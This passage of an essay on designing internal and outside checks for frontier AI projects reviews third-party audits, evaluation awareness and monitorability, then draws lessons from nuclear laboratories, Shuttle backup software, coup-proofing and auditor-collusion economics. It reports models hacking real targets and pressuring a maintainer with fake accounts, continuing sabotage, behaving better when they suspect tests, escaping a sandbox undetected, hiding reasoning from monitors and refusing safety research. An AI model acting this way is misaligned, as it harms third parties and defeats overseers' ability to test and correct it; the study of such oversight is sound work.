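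METR's review was also less independent than its status as a separate organization suggests. METR read a draft of the internal review early on, so the two reviews' agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if neither group had seen the other's work. METR also relied on Anthropic for most of its facts. It asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, but had interviewed only one by the time it published, and it couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of training compute. These arrangements worked because Anthropic cooperated, and they would be much weaker against a project that wanted to deceive its reviewers.

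METR was more critical the next year, in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerned Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed again that the risk was very low, but it knew of minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed and suspected there was more. It marked itself "Uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from such an assessment. It also objected that the main evidence for the limits of the model's abilities was a small survey of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic told METR privately that one of its sabotage experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's skill. This slightly reduced METR's concern about that result, but also made it slightly more inclined to expect unnoticed errors in the other experiments.

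METR's confidence also depended on evidence that a single project might not produce. The public had used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident, and METR said it would have been less confident otherwise. METR also drew on studies by other outsiders. If a project keeps its best model for internal use, its reviewers have no public track record or outside studies to draw on.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for sabotage by four frontier models working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. They confirmed no sabotage, but two Claude models often refused to help with safety research. Anthropic knew of such refusals, though they hadn't been a significant obstacle in its own research. In a later round, the refusals had almost vanished. When the testers gave models a task in which sabotage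 was already under way, however, Claude Mythos Preview actively continued it in 7 per cent of cases, compared with 3 per cent for Opus 4.6 and none for Opus 4.7.

AISI also discovered a serious fault by accident. In July 2026 it set Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access switched on. In nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, AISI (2026) reports, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Anthropic and AISI then investigated separately. AISI had the advantage of being able to compare models from several developers. It repeated the exercise in simulation and found similar behaviour in other companies'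 models, although it was most pronounced in Mythos 5 (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had the same advantage. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning, and described how they used and monitored AI internally. With four companies to compare, a reviewer can notice that one lacks a safeguard the other three have. The reviewer of a single project would have to know in advance which safeguards to ask about.

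Rivals can also review each other, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in August 2025 when they tested each other's models. A rival brings tests that the trainers didn't write. In a single project, a parallel team could bring its own tests and also read the other team's training data.

Outside review of this kind also depends on the developer's consent. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that in September 2026 Anthropic, for the first time, released a model without sending it to AISI beforehand. AISI did test a pre-release version of the next model, Mythos 5.2. An internal team doesn't depend on that consent in the same way, though it works for the company whose model it reviews.

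### When the model suspects a test

An audit relies on the model behaving during the test as it would in use, and this assumption is getting weaker. When AISI tested the pre-release Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96 per cent of runs that it might be in an evaluation, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026). In another test, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its thoughts.

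A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it or acting on it. During its automated audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic examined the model's internal activity to try to measure how this awareness affected its choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company found signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43 per cent of transcripts, up from 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic said little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

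Earlier experiments suggest that awareness of being tested makes models look safer than they are. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that models did more covert harm when researchers removed this awareness and less when they added it.

Auditors could need many more test runs to catch a model misbehaving if it behaves better when it suspects a test. As a rough calculation, suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of cases, and auditors want a 95 per cent chance of seeing this at least once. They need about 300 runs if the model behaves normally in all of them. If it behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test, they need about 520 runs when it suspects one in 43 per cent of runs, and about 7,500 when it does so in 96 per cent. This is the worst case, since a model that suspects a test may still misbehave. An automated audit could manage 7,500 runs, but no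 number would be enough if the model recognised every test and behaved perfectly in all of them.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also become an excuse for bad behaviour. In AISI's replications of the hacking incident, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also attacked in situations where, when researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even if the model wrote that none of it was real. Otherwise a developer could accept every good result and dismiss every bad one as role-play.

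According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI both found that newer models behaved better, but they disagree about whether the cause is better training or greater awareness of being tested. A single internal team might have published one of these explanations as the answer.

Auditors can try to make their tests more realistic. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) advises giving the model realistic data and tool responses, because inconsistencies reveal the test. Auditors can also repeat a test while suppressing the model's awareness that it is being tested, as in the experiments Hobbhahn describes, and see what changes. Or they can study the model in real use, where there is no test to detect.

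Monitoring models while they work is also difficult. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when they knew about a monitor. GPT-6 Astra can solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing out its working, whereas no model AISI had previously tested could do so for problems longer than about six minutes. In a weakly protected simulation, AISI had Mythos 5.2 try to escape from its restricted environment while a monitor checked only its actions. The model refused in 64 per cent of runs. When it did try, it escaped without raising an alarm 45 per cent of the time, which was about 16 per cent of all runs. Earlier models had escaped undetected in fewer than 15 per cent of their attempts. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill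 and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that monitors depend on are weakening, some of them faster than AISI had expected.

### Whose AI does the auditing?

People can't read millions of training examples or hold thousands of test conversations, so auditors use AI for most of this work. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn that the auditing AI may have the same secret loyalty it is supposed to find. It may also share the audited model's honest mistakes.

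The published detection rates don't measure the risk that an auditing model will protect the model it examines. Sheshadri and colleagues used a Claude model to audit Llama models, and Lamerton and Roger used Claude to search the training data of Qwen models. In both cases the auditor came from a different developer and had no reason to protect the model it examined. A project that audits its newest model with a close relative of that model can't assume the audit would work as well. Researchers could test this by planting the same loyalty in both the auditor and the audited model, then comparing the results with those of an auditor without that loyalty.

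An older model is the cheapest alternative. If nobody has altered its weights since it was trained, it can't have a fault that entered the project later. But it may share older faults, such as those caused by poisoned web pages that every version was trained on. It will also become less effective as newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, because their transcripts will contain less evidence for it to check.

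An old or separately built model is probably most useful for reading training data and code, which stay the same whoever reads them, whereas a model under audit can behave differently when there are signs of a test. Haiku 4.5 picked out poisoned conversations even though it was far from the strongest model available in 2026. Access to the data may therefore be more useful to auditors than access to the model's internals, at least with current tools. The internals are still useful, because Anthropic used them to detect awareness of testing that might not have appeared in a model's output.

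Some experimental evidence also supports Davidson's suggestion to keep the tests secret from the trainers. Sheshadri and colleagues searched automatically for prompts that made their models confess, then trained the models to withstand them. The models also confessed less often when given prompts they had never seen. After the stronger version of this training, the best tools lost most of their advantage on the models that had learned from example conversations. A training team could unintentionally have the same effect by correcting every failure the auditors report. METR raised a similar worry about Opus 4, because Anthropic had penalised the cheating it caught during training, which may have taught the model either to cheat less or to hide its cheating better.

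Complete secrecy would cause a different problem, because trainers who don't know that auditors rely on a model's written reasoning may spoil that evidence by accident, as Anthropic's grading pressure may have done. The project could tell trainers which kinds of evidence to leave alone but keep the test scenarios secret. It could also withhold the results of some scenarios from the training team unless a result is serious enough to stop the release.

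Secrecy also reduces the number of people who can spot a weak audit. Anthropic says it let its technical staff read the passages it had removed from the public version of its Opus 4.6 risk assessment. Many knowledgeable people could therefore object, including some who might have known that a claim about training was wrong. But anyone among them who wanted to get a tampered model past the next assessment could also study how the company had argued that Opus 4.6 was safe.

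## What happened when other projects ran two rival teams?

A rival team does the same work that an audit team would only check for faults. This costs far more, but governments have sometimes paid for it when a failure would be disastrous. The United States has had two laboratories designing nuclear weapons since 1952, and NASA had two companies write flight software for the Space Shuttle. Many rulers have also kept a second armed force to stop the first from overthrowing them.

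### Los Alamos and Livermore

Los Alamos, in New Mexico, designed the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The physicist Edward Teller later complained that the laboratory was doing too little to develop a hydrogen bomb. With the Air Force's support, he overcame the reluctance of the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency in charge, and a second laboratory opened at Livermore, California, in 1952. According to the National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015), the government also hoped to explore more kinds of design and reduce the risk of groupthink, so it had Livermore work on designs deliberately unlike those of Los Alamos. Its first few designs failed in tests in 1953 and 1954, and Livermore began to succeed only in 1955.

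Livermore had its own director, budget and supporters in Washington. At first it mainly built instruments for hydrogen bomb tests with Los Alamos. But according to the laboratory's own history, Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy already hoped that it would propose broader research. Such support probably helped Livermore survive its early failures. The head of a second team in an AI project would normally have no comparable supporters to turn to after falling out with the chief executive.

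Los Alamos and Livermore held more than 50 formal design competitions during the Cold War. The results included safer explosives and warheads small and light enough for submarine missiles. Bartman (2023), writing for Los Alamos, repeats a Livermore scientist's joke from the late 1980s: "The Soviets are the competition, but Los Alamos is the enemy."

These competitions are better evidence that rivals produce new ideas than that they catch each other's mistakes. Los Alamos did show that Livermore's idea for an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion was infeasible. But the laboratories reviewed each other's work only occasionally, because they could rely on nuclear tests. The United States carried out 1,032 tests before stopping in 1992.

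Since then, the laboratories have had to judge without test explosions whether warheads would work. An AI project has a similar problem, because it can't safely give an AI a real chance to seize power to see what it does. Los Alamos and Livermore now simulate their warheads using different programs and different physical models, such as models of how plutonium behaves under pressure. The laboratories tend to trust results that agree. When the results differ, they look for the reason and usually learn something about their models.

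Since 2008, each director has also received independent assessments from a team at the other laboratory. The director chooses the questions, and the team answers them with its own model of the warhead and reports directly to that director. Some current and former directors told the National Academies committee that this works because nobody wins or loses. No funding depends on the result, so both sides can speak openly.

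The committee judged the laboratories' peer review healthy and recommended that Los Alamos and Livermore keep independent design teams with different methods. The two laboratories had settled some long-standing disagreements about plutonium by comparing their methods. The committee believed that nuclear tests would have revealed few, if any, of the problems that reviewers had found.

But some of the best finds came from people outside both laboratories. Sandia, a third laboratory, designs the non-nuclear parts of the warheads. A British reviewer who had not worked on weapons systems spotted a mathematical error in a safety signal that Sandia's own reviewers had missed. Someone with experience of nuclear fuel, but none of weapons, suggested a better way to study how plutonium ages, and both design laboratories adopted it. An AI project might get some of the same benefit from a visiting expert,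 at a tiny fraction of the cost of a second training team.

Nobody has measured how many faults the second laboratory catches that one laboratory with good reviewers would miss. The National Academies committee relied largely on examples from the laboratories and on its members' own experience. The Department of Energy, which owns the laboratories, paid for the study.

The committee described the work involved in having a second laboratory, but it didn't estimate the cost either. Each laboratory takes part in about 800 reviews a year, half of them purely internal. In 1996 and 1997, two separate teams examined the whole of the W76, a Navy warhead, including its design and test history. The laboratories then replaced this exercise with smaller reviews that seemed less cumbersome.

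A later contest, to design a Reliable Replacement Warhead, left deep resentment between the laboratories. Each team criticised the other's design at a large meeting with government officials, before the designers could discuss the criticisms among themselves. Both designs improved, but Congress cancelled the programme before either team had built a prototype. The National Academies committee recommended that in future rivals review each other's work, and have a chance to respond, before they present the results to outsiders.

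An AI project could copy the private assessments by having each team build its own tests of the other's model. This would work best against honest mistakes. It would be weak protection against a team leader who had planted a fault, if that leader chose the questions and alone received the answers. Reviews would also have to be much faster than the W76 review, because a frontier model may be obsolete within a year or two, while a warhead stays in service for decades. The teams would have to remain different, too. Some observers worry that the weapons laboratories are becoming too alike as staff move between them and officials encourage them to share codes.

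### The Space Shuttle's backup software

The Space Shuttle's pilots steered entirely through its computers. Four computers ran the same program, written by IBM, and could outvote one that broke down. But a mistake in the program could disable all four at once, so NASA loaded a fifth computer of the same type with different software from the aerospace company Rockwell. The astronauts could switch to it by pressing a button.

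Chevers, in *Shuttle Avionics Software Development Trials, Tribulations, and Successes*, traces the backup to a panel of experts who thought the first test flights were too risky without one. Humphrey and Price, two NASA engineers, report that testing every possible path through IBM's program would have taken more than 10,000 years of computer time. They say NASA considered having a completely isolated team write a full second version, but rejected the idea as too expensive. NASA instead chose a simpler program that could only get the Shuttle safely into orbit or back to the ground.

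The two teams worked for different companies in different states, and each wrote its own operating system. According to *Computers in Spaceflight* (Tomayko, 1988), different parts of NASA managed their contracts. But both teams worked from the same requirements and used the same programming language and compiler, which translates code into instructions for the machine. Just before a flight in June 1983, an IBM employee discovered a bug in the compiler's latest release. Programmers had already used that release on more than 200 parts of the flight software, and they had to check them all.

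To save money, the backup team also reused the primary team's test data. In one test case, the two programs gave very similar results, and both were wrong. The mistake wasn't serious, but it led the backup team to do more analysis of its own.

The backup also caused a new kind of failure. On 10 April 1981, about 20 minutes before the Shuttle was due to launch on its first orbital flight, the backup computer failed to synchronise with the other four, and NASA postponed the launch. *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World* (Garman, 1981) explains how this happened.

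1. The backup had to follow the primary's data traffic so that it could take over at any moment. Rockwell's program gave every task a fixed time slot, whereas IBM's ran the most urgent task first. To make the two compatible, IBM put nearly all of its repeating tasks on a common timetable, but left out a few.

2. About two years before the launch, IBM made a change that introduced a short delay into the start-up process. A year later, it lengthened the delay slightly to solve an unrelated problem. This created a 1 in 67 chance that the timetable would start one cycle late when someone switched on the first computer.

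3. That happened 30 hours before the planned launch. The primary still worked normally, but the few tasks outside the timetable now ran one cycle ahead of everything else.

4. Rockwell had designed the backup to ignore any data channel with unexpected traffic, so that a failing primary couldn't corrupt it. It therefore ignored two of the four channels that carried most of the flight data.

Engineers first assumed the backup was at fault. They eventually cleared the problem by restarting the computers, and the Shuttle flew two days later. Chevers considers the episode a success for the backup because it exposed a real error in the primary. But the error was harmless except for its effect on the backup, and Chevers adds that the mission could have gone ahead safely with it. NASA's *Space Shuttle Avionics System* states that the backup must not reduce the primary's reliability in any way. Yet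 IBM had to alter the primary late in its development to accommodate the backup. Garman reports that people on the project still disagreed about whether the Shuttle had become more reliable overall.

Rivalry between the companies contributed to this mismatch. Rockwell had hoped to control the Shuttle's software by subcontracting it to IBM, but NASA hired IBM directly. Tomayko says Rockwell then spent two years arguing that IBM's type of operating system would never work, and later used its own preferred type for the backup. The disagreement made the two programs usefully different but also hard to connect.

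Later evidence is more favourable to the backup. *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (Orr, 2015) describes 15 errors in the primary software that could have killed a crew but never did, and assesses what the backup could have done about each.

| Could the backup have saved the crew? | Errors |
|---|---|
| Yes | 6 |
| Yes, if the crew recognised the problem in time or the Shuttle was still recoverable | 4 |
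| Only if the crew switched to it within about four seconds | 1 |
| No | 3 |
| No, because the primary had given it wrong guidance data, though the primary itself would have worked | 1 |

One of these errors appeared during astronaut training in September 1981, when all four primary computers in a simulator froze. The crew switched to the backup after 10 seconds, and the backup worked. In the three cases where the backup would not have helped, the primary would already have left the small steering jets without fuel.

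The backup was much better at replacing the primary than at finding its errors. Orr lists 17 serious errors and credits the primary's own software organisation with finding 10 of them. Flight simulators and a NASA test laboratory revealed six more, and a subcontractor found the last. According to the National Academies' *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996), no crew had yet needed to use the backup in flight.

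NASA's savings also shrank as the backup grew. The backup had about 12,000 computer words for the early landing tests and almost 100,000 for orbital flights. Sixty engineers were still working on it in 1983. NASA had planned to drop it after the test flights, but kept it because programmers were still finding errors in the primary and making frequent changes.

An AI project could similarly keep a simpler, separately trained model ready to take over essential work. This would cost less than a second frontier model and let the project switch off its main model without stopping everything. But a backup can't undo harm the main model has done, such as copying its weights elsewhere or corrupting data that both models use. The project would also have to practise the switch, because a backup that has only run alongside the main model may not work when it has to take control.

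### Rival security forces

Neither the weapons laboratories nor the Shuttle teams had to stop anyone from seizing power. The closest evidence comes from rulers who "counterbalance" their armies with presidential guards, militarised police or other forces outside military command. Political scientist Erica De Bruin studied these forces in *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020). The army and these forces usually have separate commanders but answer to the same ruler, much as two teams in an AI project would answer to the same chief executive.

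In an earlier article, *Preventing Coups d'état*, De Bruin combined data on security forces in many countries with 16 case studies. Coups were less likely to succeed where a ruler had rival forces, mainly because some soldiers then had a reason to resist. Making it harder for the forces to coordinate mattered less. If the same is true of an AI project, giving one team a reason to refuse to join the other would protect the project more than keeping the two from talking.

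However, rulers with rival forces did not face fewer coup attempts, and an attempt was more likely in the year after a ruler created a new force. De Bruin's explanation, given in Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2021), is that counterbalancing can make the regular army resentful. But rulers may also create new forces because they already expect a coup, and De Bruin acknowledges that the evidence can't rule this out, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*.

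The two effects can cancel out. Suppose, for example, that a ruler has a 4 per cent chance of facing a coup attempt each year and half of all attempts succeed, so the ruler has a 2 per cent chance of losing power each year. If a new force halves the success rate but doubles the chance of an attempt, the chance of losing power is still 2 per cent. The ruler might still benefit over a longer period if the extra attempts stop after the first year and the lower success rate lasts.

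Failed coups can also be very harmful. In a description of a related project, De Bruin says that about 25 per cent of civil wars begin when a state's security forces split after a failed coup. De Bruin argues that this is most likely where several independent forces are stationed near the centre of power. Unfortunately, a force has to be nearby to be much use in stopping a coup.

A reviewer, in a book note available from PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, was also unimpressed by how well rival forces prevent coups. The reviewer wanted more statistical analysis, in particular of how the results change with different measures of counterbalancing. De Bruin's findings are therefore a better guide to how rival units can help or harm than to the size of the effects.

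Rulers set up these rival forces to protect themselves from their subordinates, but an AI project may also need protection from its own leader. If the leader commands both teams, the second may help only if it is willing to disobey. Another difference is that soldiers can decide individually whether to resist, unlike copies of a single AI model, so a second team whose agents run on the first team's model would be a weak check.

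The danger of escalation may apply more directly to an AI project. If two teams each controlled AI systems capable of serious cyberattacks, a dispute about who was in charge could lead them to use those systems against each other. A project could reduce this risk by letting the second team block a training run or a release without giving it the means to attack the first. It would probably also be safer to create the second team early, before the first gets used to having sole control.

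### Separation, competition or patrons?

All the second teams had their own people and methods, and most could do enough of the job to judge the first team's work or replace it. The second teams differed in how much they competed and in who supported them, so comparing them gives some idea of why they were useful.

Keeping teams separate seems to matter more for catching honest mistakes than making them compete. IBM and Rockwell each had a contract and weren't competing for a prize, yet Rockwell's software could have saved a crew from many of IBM's errors. The weapons laboratories are a closer comparison, because the same two took part in both the Reliable Replacement Warhead contest and the private assessments. Reviewers found improvements in both, but the contest left the laboratories resentful, while the assessments built trust.

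Competition seems to matter more for producing new ideas and for keeping the second team skilled. Los Alamos and Livermore have held no full design competition since 1992. The National Academies committee feared that the labs were losing the ability to design warheads, which they need in order to review each other's work in depth. An AI team that only reviewed another team's models might likewise lose the skills that made its opinion valuable.

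Having its own supporters helps a second team survive. Sandia is the best comparison, because it had two weapons teams under one management. Its branch at Livermore opened in 1956 and took pride in designing systems unlike those of the main site in Albuquerque, though it relied on Albuquerque for many components. In the 1990s, Sandia used the separation between the sites for independent reviews. It also sometimes had to move work to the branch, because the branch didn't have enough to maintain its expertise. The branch still exists, but its work is now part of a single programme spread across both sites. The Livermore laboratory, which has its own director and supporters, is still a separate design laboratory. The end of new warhead development may explain some of this difference, since it left Sandia with less need for two design teams.

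Powerful patrons can preserve a team without preserving every check it carries out. The two design laboratories survived the 1990s, but their duplicate examination of the W76 warhead ended during that decade. NASA kept the Shuttle's backup past its planned end, even though the backup had no outside patron, because NASA could see from its error reports that it was still needed. An AI project that regularly counted the faults each team had missed would have similar evidence for keeping its second team.

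Evidence of honest mistakes won't persuade a leader who wants to misuse the project's AI. The leader can separate the teams and have them compete, but to resist misuse, the second team would also need its own reasons to do so and someone outside the project who could protect its budget and staff from the leader.

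## What keeps an internal checker honest?

A second team or an audit office is useful only if its members report what they find, and inside one project they have reasons not to. The people who set an auditor's pay may also be waiting for the model. The auditor has lunch with the engineers whose work they check, and may hope to join them in a year or two. If the auditor finds signs of a serious fault a week before a release, reporting it would delay everyone's work. Even without a bribe, the auditor may be tempted to decide that the evidence is too weak to mention.

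Economists treat dishonest checking as collusion, in which a checker and the party it checks work together against the people who rely on the check. Their models suggest several ways to keep self-interested checkers honest. An experiment in India tested a combination of these, and investigators found that some were missing at NASA and Boeing when fatal failures occurred.

### Why checkers side with the people they check

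The basic model comes from *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), a working paper by the economist Jean Tirole that preceded a better-known 1986 article. In its example, a worker makes parts, and an engineer inspects a sample and reports the number of faulty ones to their employer. If the employer can see everything the worker and the engineer give each other, a fixed salary keeps the engineer honest, because the engineer gains nothing by lying. If the worker can secretly reward the engineer, both do best when the engineer under-reports the faults and they share the gain. The employer then learns nothing, whatever they pay the engineer, and might as well not hire one.

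The result is less bleak if the employer later observes something related to the parts' true quality and can tie the engineer's pay to it. An AI project could do the same for faults that appear in use, but waiting for the most dangerous faults to appear would be too late.

Hidden rewards are seldom money, because payments are too easy to prove. A foreman who covers for the workers gets a calmer workshop. Defence contractors hire civil servants they have dealt with, and can always argue that they hired them for their talent. In an AI project, a training team could reward an auditor by helping with the auditor's code, sharing credit for a paper or putting in a good word. These favours are normal between colleagues, so a rule against them would be hard to enforce.

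Such exchanges depend on trust, and people who work together for years have time to build it. The worker also knows what the engineer saw and can tell whether the engineer kept quiet, while the employer usually can't. Tirole therefore expects organisations to move supervisors around and to pay for outside consultants, even though they know less about the work. He also warns that a lack of visible collusion isn't reassuring, because organisations that expect collusion may stop asking supervisors for judgements they couldn't trust.

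A project could combine internal and external checkers. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1993) models a firm whose shareholders can use internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude with the manager, or external auditors, who cost money but never collude. In this model, the best contract may be to rely on the internal auditors and send in the external ones at random. The assumption that external auditors never collude is generous for an AI project, since an auditor may want to be hired again.

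### Dividing what the checkers know

Another remedy is to split the checking among several auditors so that none of them knows enough to get a large bribe for staying silent. Laffont and Martimort proved in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (1999) that this can work even if every regulator is self-interested. According to *The Public Management of Risk* (Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet, 2010), it works because separated regulators each have to bargain with incomplete information.

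Suppose one auditor reads a project's training data, another reads its code, and neither sees what the other has found. An engineer who has planted a fault needs both to keep quiet and tries to bribe them. The first auditor has noticed some odd examples but doesn't know whether the second has found the code change that makes them dangerous, so the first can't judge what their own silence is worth to the engineer. They may ask for more than the engineer will pay, and some bribes will fail as a result.

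This separation can also hide a fault from honest auditors. The odd examples might look harmless to an auditor who hasn't seen the code. The project could have both auditors send their findings to a third person to combine, but that person would then know everything and have a lot of information to sell. Someone outside the project would be a better choice for this role.

Hiriart and colleagues model a division over time, in which one monitor inspects a firm before any accident and another investigates afterwards. The second monitor may uncover both the firm's carelessness and any deal the first made with the firm to hide it, so such a deal is harder to strike. Canada made a similar change in aviation. Its Department of Transport set the safety rules, licensed the airlines and investigated their accidents until the government gave the investigations to a separate board. In an AI project,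 the auditors who cleared a model shouldn't lead the inquiry when that model misbehaves, because they would be investigating their own work.

More checkers don't always mean less corruption. Hiriart and colleagues cite a model by Shleifer and Vishny in which several officials control one firm and each demands a separate bribe, so the firm pays too much in total. An AI project could have a milder form of this problem if five offices can each block a release and each expects a favour before it signs.

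### How often does someone have to re-check?

Random outside checks deter an auditor only if they are frequent enough. Suppose that keeping quiet about a fault is worth 10 to an auditor, in some unit that combines money, career and friendship, and that exposure would cost them 40. If outsiders expose a concealed fault with probability p, silence brings a certain 10 and an expected loss of 40p. To make silence unprofitable, the outsiders need

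p ≥ gain from silence / cost of exposure = 10/40 = 25 per cent.

This assumes the auditor keeps the 10 even after exposure, as with a favour already enjoyed. If exposure took that away too, 20 per cent would be enough.

Repeating a quarter of the audits is manageable, but it is enough only if the repeat audit always finds the concealed fault. If outsiders re-check a share r of the audits and find a concealed fault with probability d, then r × d must be at least 25 per cent. For d in AI audits, the table uses the success rates that Sheshadri and colleagues measured, which were 35.5 per cent with ordinary conversation and 58 per cent with the best tool.

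| Situation | Share of audits that outsiders must re-check |
|---|---|
| Gain 10, cost 40, and a re-check always finds the fault | 25% |
| A re-check finds it 58% of the time | 43% |
| A re-check finds it 35.5% of the time | 70% |
| A re-check finds it 20% of the time | Even 100% is too few |
| A re-check always finds it, but the leadership raises the gain to 30 | 75% |
| A re-check always finds it, but the leadership cuts the cost of exposure to 8 | Even 100% is too few |

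After finding a fault, the outsiders also have to show that the auditor knew about it, because an honest auditor can miss the same thing. If they can show this in only half of the cases, all the percentages in the table double, and with ordinary conversation no amount of re-checking would be enough. The project could punish every miss, but careful people might then refuse the job, and those who took it might raise an alarm about everything. Logs of which files and test results an auditor opened would help the outsiders tell whether the auditor hid a fault or missed it.

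Harsher penalties for the auditor reduce the number of re-checks needed. Kofman and Lawarrée found that harsher penalties for the people under audit can have the opposite effect, because a manager with more to lose will offer a larger bribe. If threatening to dismiss a training lead for any serious fault raises the value of the auditor's silence from 10 to 20, the required exposure rate rises from 25 to 50 per cent. This is a reason to treat trainers' honest mistakes leniently and save severe penalties for concealment.

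The last two rows of the table cover the case where the project's leaders want the fault to stay hidden. They can promote, or decline to punish, an auditor who stays silent about it, or they can choose which audits the outsiders repeat. The deterrent works only if someone outside the project sets the penalty and chooses which audits to repeat.

Outside re-checkers may be corruptible too. In *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, Kofman and Lawarrée (1996) dropped the assumption of an incorruptible auditor and asked whether two self-interested auditors could police each other. Suppose two auditors separately examine an engineer's work, and the engineer would give up at most 20 to hide a fault. Both auditors must keep quiet, so the engineer can offer them no more than 10 each. The project penalizes an auditor by more than 10 for staying silent when the other reports the fault,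 and gives a reward of more than 10 to an auditor who exposes a silent colleague. Each auditor then does better by telling the truth, whatever the other does. The reward must stay below 20, or the engineer and an auditor could profit by arranging an exposure and splitting the reward.

Using two auditors for everything would be expensive, so Kofman and Lawarrée also studied sending the second one only sometimes. The scheme fails if the auditors always know whether they are first or second, or if they never know. It works if the project sometimes tells the second auditor that they are second, and never lets the audited party know whether it has done so. A second auditor who knows that a colleague has already taken a bribe can collect a reward for exposing them, and so will demand more to stay silent than the audited party can still afford.

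The scheme also depends on the two auditors not talking to each other, and collusion becomes more likely when the same people meet repeatedly. Kofman and Lawarrée think a government or a large corporation has enough auditors to prevent this, but a frontier AI project may have only a few dozen people who can audit its best model, most of whom know one another. Kofman and Lawarrée also assume that every auditor sees the truth perfectly, so if two reports differ, one must be a lie, but two honest AI auditors often find different things.

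### A randomised trial of honest auditing

The best evidence that such remedies work comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential for pollution have had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could serve a plant for at most three years in a row and could lose their licence for a false report. But an audit often cost less than taking the measurements would have, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

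Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. They kept the old system for one group and changed four things for the other.

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average.
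3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To measure how dishonest auditors were under the old system, the colleges also took readings at some plants that had stayed in it. For soot and other airborne particles, auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these plants met the legal limit, including 73 per cent just below it. The colleges found that 59 per cent were over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors reported about 29 percentage points more compliance than the colleges found.

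Under the new system, the gap shrank by roughly 80 per cent, to about 5 points. Some auditing firms worked in both groups, and the results held when Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's work in one group with its work in the other. The same firms therefore reported more honestly where the incentives were better. Hiring people of good character may still matter in an AI project, but this result suggests that a project shouldn't rely on it.

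The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut their emissions. Those plants had the most to fear from an accurate report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for large violations. In the year before the trial, it had cut off the utilities of about a tenth of the plants. If an AI project released its models regardless of what auditors found, more honest audits would give its training teams little reason to make the models safer.

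The reforms came as one package, so the trial can't show how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues have some non-randomized evidence that paying for accuracy helped on its own. They also argue that the parts depend on one another. Without re-checks, a better-paid auditor could still take a bribe on top of the fee. Re-checks would be weak unless auditors were assigned at random, because auditors could still win customers by being known as lenient. A project that copied only the cheapest part might get very little of the benefit.

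The package also did not end false reporting. In the reformed group, auditors still reported 39 per cent of particle readings as just below the limit, while the colleges found 14 per cent there. About three in ten plants under either system submitted no audit in a given year, though adjusting for this hardly changed the results.

By the earlier formula, a 20 per cent re-check deters an auditor only if the loss from exposure is at least five times the gain from silence. In the first year, the researchers had announced no penalty, though auditors may have expected to lose future work. Each auditor also took many readings, which makes a low re-check rate a stronger deterrent than it seems. If an auditor falsified ten independent readings, the colleges would have an 89 per cent chance of repeating at least one (1 − 0.8¹⁰). An AI project releases few models, so re-checking one release in five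 would be a poor deterrent. The project could get closer to the Gujarat design by having outsiders repeat a random fifth of the individual tests behind every release.

Pollution is easier to re-check than a model's hidden objectives. Two laboratories with the same instruments should get nearly the same reading, whereas AI auditors have no agreed measure of whether a model is safe. The trial also had a regulator that wanted accurate reports. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, a brief from an organisation that supports such evaluations, the regulator approved the reforms under study and had people on the research team, so the trial can't show what would happen if the people in charge preferred not to know.

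### The submarine programme

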